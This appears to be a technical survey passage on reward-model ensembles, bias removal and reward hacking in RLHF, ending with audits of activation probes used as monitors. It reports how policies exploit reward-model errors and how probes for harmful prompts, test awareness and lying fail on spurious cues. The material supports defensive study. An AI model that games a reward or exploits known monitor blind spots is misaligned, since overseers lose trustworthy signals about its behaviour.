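Pretraining several language models is expensive. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, tried to get diversity more cheaply with a training penalty. All members share one frozen pretrained model, and each adds its own low-rank adapter, or LoRA. Where the frozen model multiplies a hidden state $z$ by a weight matrix $W$, member $n$ computes

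$$Wz+B_nA_nz .$$

The matrix $A_n$ has a small number of rows, $r$, and each row measures the hidden state along one direction. $B_n$ converts these measurements into changes to the layer's output. For a seven-billion-parameter model, the number of trained parameters in the whole ensemble is only 1.25% of the model's parameter count.

Adapters that start from different random values can still end up producing similar scores. To prevent this, Zhai and colleagues stack the matrices $A_1,\dots,A_N$ into one tall matrix $A$. If all members read the same directions, the rank of $A$, its number of linearly independent rows, is only $r$. If every member reads different directions, the rank can be as high as $Nr$. Rank is hard to optimize directly, so they use the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values $s_i$. Training maximizes the usual preference objective, computed from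 the members' average score, plus a multiple of

$$\frac{\lVert A\rVert_*}{\lVert A\rVert_F}=\frac{\sum_i s_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i s_i^2}} .$$

Dividing by the Frobenius norm keeps the members from increasing the ratio just by enlarging all their weights. For a given Frobenius norm, the sum of the singular values is largest when they are all equal. A low-rank matrix has many singular values at zero, and a small increase in one of them raises the sum while hardly affecting the Frobenius norm. The penalty therefore raises the rank by strengthening directions that the members had not been using.

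If two members have one row each, both of length 1, and the rows point the same way, the singular values are $\sqrt2$ and 0 and the ratio is 1. The ratio is 1.22 when the rows are 30 degrees apart, 1.37 at 60 degrees, and 1.41, its maximum, at 90 degrees. Rows pointing in opposite directions also give a ratio of 1, since $B_n$ can reverse a sign. The squared cosine that Ross and colleagues applied to input gradients also ignores sign, but this penalty acts on weights.

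| Reward model | Fully fine-tuned single model | LoRA ensemble | LoRA ensemble with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 330 million parameters, summaries | 69.4% | 69.7% | 69.7% |
| Seven billion parameters, assistant replies | 68.5% | 71.0% | 72.0% |

The penalty improved accuracy by one point on assistant replies and not at all on summaries. It also made disagreement grow gradually as the policy moved away from its starting point. In the ordinary LoRA ensemble, disagreement rose rapidly at first, which made it hard to distinguish good responses from those of an overoptimized policy.

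Overoptimization still occurred with a diverse ensemble: the gold score fell when the policy trained against the ensemble's mean score. It stopped falling only when Zhai and colleagues also subtracted a multiple of the members' standard deviation from the reward. Their main comparison was between this full method and a single reward model without the deduction, so it doesn't show how much of the gain depends on forced diversity. For assistant replies, the gold model was also smaller than the reward models, with three billion parameters rather than seven billion. The researchers chose it because it had more training data.

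Members with different weights can still use the same feature, as with perpendicular input gradients. Suppose a hidden state has three coordinates, where the first two both encode the response's length and the third encodes its correctness. If one member reads the first coordinate and another reads the second, their rows are perpendicular and the ratio is at its maximum of 1.41, but both members score only length. A pair that reads the first and third coordinates gets the same ratio. This example is plausible because language models often encode a property redundantly. The penalty also ignores $B_n$, which can give zero weight to any direction that $A_n$ reads.

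Computing the preference objective from the average score creates another loophole. If one member outputs $s+g$ and another $s-g$, their average is $s$ for any $g$, so together they could fit the labels while disagreeing about something irrelevant to quality. DivDis and the gradient alignment penalty, by contrast, require each model to fit the labels on its own. Showing that the LoRA members use different cues would require testing them on data in which known cues conflict, or measuring how correlated their errors are.

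### Averaging weights instead of scores

*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard et al., 2024) takes nearly the opposite approach. It fine-tunes several reward models from the same pretrained model and averages their weights into a single reward model, which takes no more compute to run than any of the originals. Averaging works because models fine-tuned from the same starting point are usually "linearly mode connected", meaning that models on the straight line between their weights also work well.

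If the members' weights are close together, the averaged model's score is, to first order, approximately the average of the members' scores. Weight averaging therefore has roughly the same benefits and weakness as averaging the scores. It leaves only one score, so a developer can no longer use the minimum or penalize disagreement. The members must also share pretraining, and Eisenstein and colleagues found such members less diverse. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that weight averaging does not remove every spurious correlation or bias in the preference data.

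Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, compared these methods in reinforcement learning with a 1.1-billion-parameter model. Their own method trains eight copies of parts of one network, called experts, and merges them into a single reward model. Training usually activates only some of the experts at a time. With one expert always active and four or six others active at a time, the merged model generally led to higher scores from a 13-billion-parameter evaluator than WARM or a four-member ensemble under any of the three rules. However, its scores also peaked and then declined.

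These reward models are weak. On one set of human preferences, the single model matched 44.6% of labels, the ensemble mean 55.0% and the best merged model 57.6%. The evaluator was also trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it may share their errors.

### How many independent judges an ensemble contains

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a formula for the loss of protection when errors are correlated. Suppose each of $J$ reward models makes an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and the average correlation between two members' errors is $\rho$. The variance of the mean's error combines $J$ individual variances with $J(J-1)$ covariances, all divided by $J^2$:

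$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e)=\sigma^2\left(\frac1J+\frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)=\frac{\sigma^2}{J_{\text{eff}}},\qquad J_{\text{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}.$$

The effective size $J_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of independent reward models that would give the same error variance as the ensemble. For five members whose errors have a correlation of $\rho = 0.5$, it is $5/(1+4\times0.5)$, or about 1.7. $J_{\text{eff}}$ approaches $1/\rho$ as the ensemble grows, so at this correlation no ensemble reduces error variance more than two independent models would.

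| Correlation between errors | 2 members | 5 members | 20 members | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 20 | None |
| 0.2 | 1.67 | 2.78 | 4.17 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 1.90 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

Reducing the correlation between members helps more than adding members. Five members with a correlation of 0.2 have a larger effective size than any number of members with a correlation of 0.5.

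The next step is to ask how much best-of-n selection can exploit the remaining error. Afrin and Shihab prove that the ensemble overstates the quality of the response it selects by at most

$$\sqrt{2\,\operatorname{Var}(\bar e)\log n}$$

on average, apart from a constant that is the same for all responses to a prompt and cannot affect the choice. (The paper writes $K$ for the number of responses, so its bound grows with the square root of $\log K$.) The proof assumes that large errors are no more common than in a normal distribution with this variance. The average loss in quality, compared with the best of the $n$ responses, is at most twice this bound.

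With $\sigma=1$ and $n=64$, the bound is 2.88 for a single reward model. Five independent members lower it to 1.29, but five members with a correlation of 0.5 lower it only to 2.23. Infinitely many such members would lower it to 2.04. More sampling can undo the improvement from five correlated members, since their bound returns to 2.88 at $n=1{,}024$.

These guarantees apply to selection from a suitable distribution of responses. They also apply to a search guided by earlier scores, but only if the ensemble's errors stay centered on zero throughout the search. Reinforcement learning can violate this condition by moving the policy toward responses that the whole ensemble overrates, as happened with the lists.

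### Why disagreement cannot reveal a shared error

Suppose each member's error is $c+u_j$, where $c$ is common to all members and $u_j$ is specific to member $j$. Averaging the $J$ members' scores leaves $c$ unchanged and reduces the variance of the individual parts by a factor of $J$. Because $c$ also cancels when the scores are compared, a developer who can see only the scores cannot detect it from the members' disagreement, which depends only on the individual parts.

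| Ensemble of five | Variance of shared error | Variance of individual errors | Average disagreement | Error variance of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly shared errors | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Only individual errors | 0 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The ensemble with ten times as much disagreement has less than a quarter of the error variance. Low disagreement can mean that all members are right or that all are wrong in the same way.

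Afrin and Shihab prove that no statistic computed from the members' scores can solve this. If a function $h$ of the response averages zero over responses to the prompt, adding $h$ to the true quality and subtracting it from every member's error leaves all the scores unchanged. For instance, if every reward model rates lists one point higher, lists might be one point better, or they might be no better and the models share an error. The scores are identical in both cases, and so is anything a developer could compute from them, including the minimum, the variance and the correlation between members. Only an outside measure of quality, or an assumption about how errors arise, can distinguish the two.

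This also makes disagreement less useful for choosing which responses people should label. Afrin and Shihab report that *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) found this method no better than choosing at random. Afrin and Shihab's own pilot, with three training runs, was too small to settle whether selecting high-disagreement prompts helps.

### Measuring shared error in real reward models

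Afrin and Shihab measured the errors of four reward models from three model families against a held-out fifth model. The ensemble's effective size was about 1.5 for each of the two small language models that generated responses, equivalent to an average error correlation of about 0.55. They also cite Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), which found that nine frontier language model judges from seven families were equivalent to only about two independent votes. Using models from different developers therefore does not ensure independent errors.

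When selecting the best of 32 responses, a four-member ensemble overstated quality by 33% to 46% less than a single model did, but its loss in quality relative to the best available response was only 10% to 16% smaller. An ensemble can therefore overstate quality much less without choosing much better responses. The comparison used one particular model as the baseline, so the differences may partly reflect which models were in the ensemble.

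A second audit avoided that problem by testing every combination of five reward models on math problems, where an exact check of the answer shows whether a response is correct. For 44 of the 120 test problems, at least one of the 32 responses was correct. The mean of all five models selected a correct response for 12 problems, and the best single model, chosen on separate data, did so for 9. The minimum, the variance-based rules and a method that models shared confounders each selected correct responses for 11 to 13. None of the differences from the mean was statistically reliable.

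The full ensemble gained an average of 2.8 percentage points over the five possible single models, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. The response generator solved only 3% of problems per attempt, so the audit is weak evidence about stronger models. Selecting by the ensemble mean still missed 32 of the 44 problems that a perfect judge would have got right.

### What two independent measures would add

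When no exact check exists, audits have to use an imperfect measure of quality, which Afrin and Shihab call an anchor. Suppose the anchor equals true quality plus independent noise. Subtracting the anchor from each member's score puts the same noise into every estimated error, so the noise looks exactly like an error that all members share. It does not change the measured disagreement between members.

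Two anchors with independent noise solve this problem. The researcher estimates the ensemble's error with each anchor and computes the covariance of the two estimates. This covariance estimates the variance of the true error, because both estimates contain the true error and the independent noise averages out. In a simulation where the true error variance was 0.625, one anchor gave variance estimates of 0.87 to 1.63, depending on its noise, and two anchors gave 0.62 every time.

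The anchors must also be independent of the ensemble. If an anchor shares the members' error $c$, subtracting its score removes $c$, and the audit shows no shared error. More generally, a bias that an anchor shares with the ensemble makes shared error look smaller than it is, while independent noise in the anchor makes it look larger. Eisenstein and colleagues added their second evaluator to guard against such shared biases, and it revealed more reward hacking than the first.

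For math or code, an exact check and a held-out judge could serve as two reasonably independent anchors. Independent anchors are harder to find for open-ended answers. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families as anchors and found a rank correlation of 0.42 on math problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. The estimated loss in quality on open-ended prompts was 4.0 with one anchor and 7.3 with the other. Human raters could be another anchor, but they would not be independent if the reward models had learned the raters' biases.

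It is also hard to limit the error precisely. Afrin and Shihab derived a guaranteed limit that uses two anchors and does not assume normally distributed errors, then applied it to the math problems with 80 pairs of responses. In all 855 cases, it was no lower than the limit implied by the range of the scores alone. They estimate that a useful guarantee would take about 100,000 pairs.

### Penalizing unusual responses

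Without an outside measure, a method has to assume where errors occur. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) assume that a reward model is reliable on typical responses and unreliable on unusual ones. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses, then subtract a multiple of its prediction error from the reward. The prediction error tends to be large on unfamiliar responses, even if every member of an ensemble would have scored them highly.

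The table gives the share of correct answers when selecting the best of 512 responses. The researchers trained the predictor only on problems like those in GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

| Benchmark | Reward model | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the reward model alone had reached 79.3% accuracy with fewer responses before declining, so the penalty prevented most of the overoptimization. On the other two benchmarks, ignoring the reward model and selecting the most typical response worked best. Much of the benefit therefore comes from avoiding strange responses rather than correcting how the reward model judges ordinary ones. A wrong answer padded with ordinary sentences may look typical, so the penalty might not remove length bias.

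## Removing one bias from a reward model

Ensembles and penalties on unusual responses don't reliably remove length bias, so many developers pick a known cue and try to remove its effect on the reward directly. This approach is the main alternative to making the reward depend on more features, and it requires developers to first find out which cues their data contain.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates this search. A language model receives unlabeled examples and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. The method keeps a pattern only if it predicts the label in two separate parts of the data. The paper applies the search to RewardBench 2, a recent reward model benchmark with six subsets.

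| Subset | Patterns that predict the label |
|---|---|
| Focus | Length and formatting, mostly in rejected responses |
| Safety | Refusal phrases, above all apologetic refusals (odds ratio 161) |
| Ties | Length (odds ratio 2.0) |
| Math | A teacherly opening |
| Factuality | Markdown headers |
| Precise instruction following | None of 95 candidates |

The odds ratio compares the odds of a label when the pattern is present with the odds when it is absent, so a ratio of 1 means no association. Some of these patterns may be legitimate. For example, the right answer to a dangerous request is often a refusal, so refusal phrases partly reflect what the safety label is supposed to measure.

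Ravuru and Srivastava did not check whether any reward model uses these patterns, and their experiments on text classifiers show that a model may not use a pattern even when the correlation is strong. They edited ten patterns out of sentence pairs while preserving the meaning, then measured how the predictions changed. BERT depended on nine of the patterns and RoBERTa on six. Neither depended on the pattern in which the first sentence contains "always" or "every" and the second contains "never" or "no", even though its odds ratio was 10. The search also misses any cue that a line of code cannot express, such as flattery.

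Removing a cue can increase some errors even when the search finds the right one. On the CivilComments toxicity data, most of the patterns the search found involved demographic groups. One remedy trains a small model on the patterns alone, so that the main classifier learns mainly what the small model cannot explain. Compared with applying the same remedy to a list of insults, this made the classifier more accurate on harmless comments but less accurate on toxic ones for all eight groups. An oversight classifier corrected this way would raise fewer false alarms but miss more abuse.

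### Splitting the representation

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to remove spurious cues without naming them. Their method, CausalRM, uses an encoder to split a reward model's hidden state into a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part. The layer that produces the score receives only the causal part. Training combines four objectives:

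1. The causal part should predict people's preferences.
2. The causal part should carry as little information as possible.
3. A second scoring layer tries to predict preferences from the non-causal part, and the encoder learns to make it fail.
4. A decoder should be able to reconstruct the original hidden state from the two parts together.

These objectives may not put length in the non-causal part. If length predicts the label, the second scoring layer can use it, so the third objective pushes length out of the non-causal part. The decoder still needs length, so it has to get it from the causal part. Only the limit on information discourages encoding length there, and length takes very little information to encode. The word "causal" therefore describes the method's aim, and experiments have to show whether the method achieves it.

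In the most informative experiment, Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred responses and 20% of rejected ones in a set of dialogue preferences. If the additions were independent, the phrase appeared on only one response in 68% of pairs, and that response was the preferred one in 94% of those. In the test data, the phrase was equally common in preferred and rejected responses. An ordinary reward model scored 59.2% when trained on the altered data and 70.6% when trained on the original data. CausalRM scored 70.6% and 72.3%, respectively.

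This difference is large, but the phrase was uninformative or misleading in many of the training pairs. If the correlation were complete, none of the four objectives would mark the phrase as the spurious cue.

CausalRM also helped when there was no planted cue. On dialogue data unlike the training data, its accuracy was 62.3%, compared with 59.7% for an ordinary reward model. A seven-billion-parameter language model trained on math with CausalRM solved 74.0% of problems like those used in training, compared with 67.8% when trained with the ordinary reward model and 72.5% with the best rival method.

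### Editing the reward head

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) edits a finished reward model without retraining it. The team assembled 1,203 pairs of a good answer and a "hacked" one, which has a specific flaw such as an invented authority or a missing step. In the 784 pairs about law, policy and compliance, the hacked answers are only 1% longer on average, so length explains little of the reward model's errors.

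Eight open reward models preferred the good answer in 68% to 84% of pairs. Several did badly on pairs where the hacked answer differed only by leaving out the caveats. The worst model preferred the good answer in only 21% of these pairs. It was a three-billion-parameter model from the GRM family, which grew out of the work on text-generation penalties.

The edit relies on the last step of a reward model being linear. The score is $w\cdot h$, where $h$ is the final hidden state and $w$ is a vector called the reward head. For each kind of flaw that they target, Liu and colleagues take the training pairs that fool the reward model and average the difference in hidden state between the hacked answer and the good one. This gives one direction per flaw. Together the directions span a "hacking subspace", and the edit is

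$$w_{\text{new}}=w-\alpha Pw,$$

where $P$ projects a vector onto this subspace and $\alpha$ sets the strength.

Suppose the hidden state has two coordinates, correctness and polish, and the reward head is $(1,2)$. If hacked answers differ from good ones along the direction $(-0.6,\,0.8)$, they wrongly score $-0.6+1.6=1$ point higher. An edit with $\alpha=1$ changes the reward head to $(1.6,\,1.2)$, which scores the two answers equally. With $\alpha=1.25$ it becomes $(1.75,\,1.0)$, and the good answer scores 0.25 points higher. The same argument applies to several directions, which explains why the edit strengths the researchers chose, from 1.1 to 2.5, are all above 1.

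For each reward model, they targeted the three or four professional flaws on which it did worst. The eight models' average score on these flaws rose from 62% to 86%, compared with 70% for the better of two fine-tuning methods. The paper's text gives a gain of 21.1 points, slightly less than its model-by-model results imply. On other flaws, five models improved and three got worse by up to two points, although the text reports that all eight improved. Two of the largest models became almost five points worse at rejecting polished but wrong answers.

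Liu and colleagues estimated a single general "style" direction from the difference between long and short good answers. Removing it lowered performance on the targeted flaws by 0.8 points on average, and by 15 points for one model. Removing the hacking directions raised performance by 16.7 points, but by 5.3 points if their style component was first subtracted. The flaws apparently involve style in combination with other features. The researchers did not use the edited reward models to train a policy or select responses, so it is unknown what a policy would exploit next.

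### Training on ties

*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) adds training pairs in which the two responses are equally good but differ in the spurious cue. Each response counts as the winner half the time. The paper's experiments on language models use direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The policy's probabilities, relative to those of the original model, act as an implicit reward.

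If the two responses in a tie differ in implicit reward by $m$, the loss is

$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(m)+\log\sigma(-m)\big],$$

which is lowest at $m=0$. In a model whose implicit reward is linear in its features, a tie pushes against the spurious cue with a strength proportional to $\tanh(m/2)$. That is 0.76 for a difference of 2, 0.10 for a difference of 0.2, and zero if the model already scores the responses equally. Moya and colleagues therefore train first on the ordinary pairs, then choose the ties with the largest differences and train again from the start. They prove that, under simplifying assumptions, no other rule based only on these differences does better on average, as long as the ties have little total weight.

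The tests of the method used a one-billion-parameter model and a cue whose correlation with the correct answer reversed between training and test. In one task, the model recommends a hotel. Price, distance and star rating determine the better choice, while seven other details, such as the age of the building, merely correlate with it. In the other task, the safer answer usually contains more emojis.

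| Task | 500 random ties | 500 ties with the largest differences |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

When a cue is completely correlated with quality, ties provide the missing information because they hold quality fixed while the cue varies. But the developer must know the cue and be able to change it without affecting quality. Deleting emojis is easy, but shortening an answer without removing anything useful is much harder. If the shorter answer is worse, labeling the pair a tie teaches the reward model to ignore a real difference in quality.

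### A length penalty that raised confidence

All these methods are meant to make the reward less sensitive to particular cues. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues study what happens to the other cues when a policy is trained on the corrected reward.

They start with the simplest correction. Let $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_K$ be measured cues, such as length and expressed confidence, and let $\tilde R$ be the reward model's score. A linear regression on a fixed set of audit responses gives the score's reliance $g_i$ on each cue. The correction subtracts the contribution of one cue:

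$$M_i(\tilde R)=\tilde R-g_i\phi_i .$$

On the audit responses, reliance on cue $i$ is now exactly zero and reliance on the other cues is unchanged, so auditing these responses again will always show that the correction worked. But a policy trained on the new reward writes different responses, in which the cues may be related differently.

Lamparth and colleagues classify the outcome by comparing a policy trained on the corrected reward with one trained on the original.

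| True quality | No other spurious cue changes | Another spurious cue changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

The same correction can also fall into different cells depending on which audit responses the developer used to estimate $g_i$. The researchers count this sensitivity as another kind of failure.

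In their main experiment, they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning for 600 steps, using an eight-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. They subtracted $\lambda$ points from the reward for every 100 tokens, with $\lambda$ set to 0, 4 or 8, and ran four random seeds at each setting. The penalty has the same form as the correction above, but they chose its coefficient by hand.

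| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have called the penalty a success. Reinforcement learning without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at the original model's level, so the penalty caused the damage.

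A likely explanation for the extra confidence is that hedges take up words, and reward models already tend to score confident answers higher. The GRM model's preference for answers without caveats fits this. Confidence is a less certain explanation for the fall in accuracy. It rose by only four points while accuracy fell by fifteen, and a policy pushed to be brief may leave out reasoning that would have helped it find the answer. The experiment also covers only one policy and one reward model.

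Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, did not change significantly, although a length penalty could in principle favor sycophantic responses. The researchers examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others.

### Why audit data cannot separate the outcomes

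Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on the audit data can always show whether a bias was removed or moved. They construct cases that look identical in the audit but turn out differently after training.

In a simple example, a reward model adds up a response's length, confidence and correctness, which are uncorrelated in the audit data. True quality is correctness alone. The correction removes length, leaving a score that is confidence plus correctness.

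The table compares four starting policies whose responses have different correlations between the features. Each feature has mean zero and variance one. If the features are normally distributed and training uses a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, removing length from the reward changes each feature's mean by $-\rho/\beta$, where $\rho$ is the feature's correlation with length. The table uses $\beta=1$.

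| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with correctness | Change in confidence | Change in true quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

In the third row, the starting policy's longer answers tend to be less confident and slightly more correct, so shortening them raises confidence and lowers quality. All four rows have the same audit responses, with the same original reward, corrected reward and true quality for each response. Any score computed from these, such as accuracy, win rate or correlation with length, is also the same in every row, so even an auditor who knew the true quality of every audit response could not tell the rows apart.

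The original proof uses a positive correlation between length and confidence, so confidence falls when length falls. The definition of substitution counts a change in either direction, which is broader than the everyday sense of a bias moving elsewhere. The table reverses the sign of the correlation, so confidence rises when length falls. This case is more worrying, and the same argument still holds.

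The theorem shows that audits can fail in this way, but not how often they do. It also requires the audit responses to come from a different source than the starting policy. If they came from that policy and $\beta$ were known, a developer could estimate the outcome of training on each reward, without doing the training, by giving more weight to the responses that the reward favors. This estimate becomes unreliable when training leads to responses that the starting policy rarely produces.

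Ranking accuracy also doesn't measure the scale of the scores. Doubling every score leaves all rankings unchanged but has the same effect on training as halving the KL penalty. Removing a cue usually changes this scale, so it can also strengthen or weaken optimization. If reward hacking falls after a correction, the reason may only be that the policy was optimized less strongly.

### Testing what the policy writes

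The remedy is to optimize responses against both rewards, then measure true quality and the other cues in the results. The researchers prove in a second theorem that this is enough to identify the outcome, though the proof follows almost directly from their definitions of the outcomes. They recommend using best-of-n selection or a short run of reinforcement learning, starting from at least two policies with different origins, and reporting at least length, confidence and sycophancy.

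They tried this on Huang and colleagues' (2025) correction for length bias, which fits a smooth curve to the relation between score and length and subtracts it. Across responses to all prompts in the AlpacaEval benchmark, the average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037 for five reward models. That figure mixes differences between prompts with differences between answers to the same prompt, and only differences between answers to the same prompt affect which one best-of-n selects. Within prompts, the four strongest reward models preferred shorter answers after the correction, and in three of them this bias was stronger than their original bias toward longer answers. On math problems, all five preferred longer answers after the correction, and accuracy under best-of-n selection fell by 3.6 points for one of them.

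Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on removing biases from preference learning and found that none had enough evidence to show success. True quality fell in at least one setting in five of them, though the evidence for two of these comes from the new tests. Another 12 measured the policy's responses and reported an improvement, but did not track a stated set of other cues. The remaining 13 did not measure the quality of the policy's responses. None of the 30 measured confidence in the policy's responses, even though a length penalty is likely to affect it. The missing evidence doesn't mean that these methods failed, and some may work well.

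Tests on a policy's responses can rule out substitution only among the cues that someone measures. Open-ended answers also have few independent measures of quality, which limits these tests as it does audits of ensembles.

### One spurious cue or several

Li and colleagues (2023) describe a similar pattern in image classifiers, a "whac-a-mole dilemma" in which suppressing one shortcut makes a network rely more on others. The same could happen with the pneumonia X-rays described earlier. Erasing the metal token would leave any other trace of the hospital, such as the scanner's typical contrast, and that trace would predict the training labels just as well.

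Spurious cues complicate the case for using many features. A reward that depends on one spurious cue fails completely when that cue stops working, but the failure is easy to notice and a single correction can fix it. If the reward depends on five, it fails more gradually, and the policy can still exploit the other four after the first correction.

The Gaussian model from the proof gives a sense of the sizes involved. Suppose a reward puts a total weight of 1 on spurious cues that are unrelated to quality, and $\beta=1$. If it spreads this weight evenly over $k$ cues with correlation $\rho$, training raises the score through those cues by

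$$\frac1k+\frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho ,$$

the same expression that gives the error variance of an average of $k$ correlated reward models.

| Spurious cues in the reward | Score gained through them | Score gained after removing length | Increase in length after removing it from the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Length and four uncorrelated cues | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Length and four others, all correlated at 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

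As with ensembles, spreading the weight helps much less when the cues are correlated. In the last row, the policy's answers still get longer after the correction because the other four cues are correlated with length. A developer who saw this might add a stronger length penalty, even though the reward no longer depends on length.

The calculation assumes that the total spurious weight stays fixed, but a penalty that spreads reliance may change it. The penalty could give weight to spurious cues that the model would otherwise have ignored, or take weight from correctness. Comparing optimized responses with and without the penalty would again show whether this happens, provided the comparison covers a broad set of cues. Measuring only length, confidence and sycophancy would have missed the change in the chat assistant that began answering in lists after training against an ensemble.

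## Audits of activation probes used as monitors

A probe is much smaller than a reward model, but it can pick up a spurious cue just as easily. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes a score $w\cdot x+b$ from an activation vector $x$, where $w$ and $b$ are trained to fit the labels. The vector has thousands of entries, which encode a text's topic, format and language along with whatever the developer wants to detect. Any property that differs between the positive and negative examples helps the probe fit the labels.

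The two classes of prompts differ in many properties because developers tend to take them from different sources. Harmful prompts often come from safety benchmarks and harmless ones from collections of ordinary instructions, so a probe can fit the labels perfectly by recognizing which source a prompt came from.

### Probes that measured something else

In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) examined probes meant to detect whether a language model is processing a test question or a real user's request. Test questions usually follow a rigid format, such as multiple choice, and users' requests don't. Devbunova trained one probe on test questions and user requests in their usual formats, with prompt lengths matched. A second probe's training data also included conversational test prompts and user requests rewritten as benchmark questions. The table gives the share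 of prompts each probe classified as tests.

| Prompts | Usual training data | All four kinds in training |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions, benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test prompts, conversational | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests, conversational | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests, benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The first probe had learned the template's format. Rewriting user requests in a formal academic tone, without the template, barely changed its outputs. The second probe looks far better, but its test prompts came from the same sources as its training prompts. All the conversational test prompts came from one dialogue dataset, so the probe may only be detecting that dataset.

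*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how a lie detector can fail when two features are completely correlated in its training data. A language model learned a game in which it tells a secret bit truthfully to an ally and reports the opposite to a rival. With allies, the true bit always matches the answer the game calls for, so a probe trained only on those conversations could track either. On conversations with rivals, to whom the model always lied, such a probe had an area under the ROC curve of 0.006. It ranked the cases almost perfectly backwards, which a developer might take as a sign that the model had hidden the truth. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, which shows that the information was present. But this probe also had about twice as many training examples, so breaking the correlation may not explain the whole gain.

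Jayabahu also found a case of underspecification. Two probes fitted under different system prompts both classified new ally conversations perfectly, but on the same rival conversations one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

### Harmful prompts and their templates

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, audited probes that detect harmful prompts on seven language models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They trained each probe on harmless instructions from the Alpaca dataset and harmful prompts from one of two benchmarks, then tested it on three other datasets. The table gives the range of accuracy across the seven models.

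| Source of harmful training prompts | New prompts, same sources | Dolly (all harmless) | HarmBench (all harmful) | AdvBench (all harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.2–100% | 79.2–87.6% | 10.5–30.5% | 12.1–43.4% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8–99.4% | 89.0–95.2% | 0.0–7.5% | 0.4–15.2% |

Accuracy fell by 56 to 99 points on the harmful datasets but only 4 to 21 on the harmless one. (The paper's text gives an overall range of 15 to 99, which doesn't match its table.) The probes mostly failed by classifying unfamiliar harmful prompts as harmless.

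These figures may exaggerate how much worse the probes became at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. Each new dataset contains only one class, so accuracy is the share of prompts on one side of a fixed threshold. If the shift lowered every score, a probe could still rank harmful prompts above harmless ones but have an accuracy near zero on a dataset of harmful prompts. Results that don't depend on a threshold show a smaller drop. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) cites an earlier study by Fomin in which testing on datasets left out of training lowered the area under the ROC curve by 8 to 16 points. That study found that dataset-specific shortcuts among the probes' features did not causally explain the drop.

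Wang and colleagues then tested what the probes had learned. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in each malicious prompt but keep its structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes had classified 98.6% to 100% of the original prompts correctly, but they correctly labeled only 8% to 37% of the rewritten ones "harmless", a drop of 63 to 91 points. When GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless versions to remove the original phrasing, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%. With Llama-3.1-8B and AdvBench, for example, accuracy fell from 99.5% to 20.6%, then rose to 96.0%.

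The researchers call the cue that remained after the rewriting an "instructional pattern". They tested a second cue, trigger words, with harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of these prompts.

The experiments show that both cues matter but don't fully separate their effects. A question about killing a process is also phrased like a harmful question, so a false alarm on it may come from either cue. The rewriting was also imperfect. The instructions asked GPT-4o for similar-sounding substitutes, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money", and the activations for such odd phrases may still resemble those for the original.

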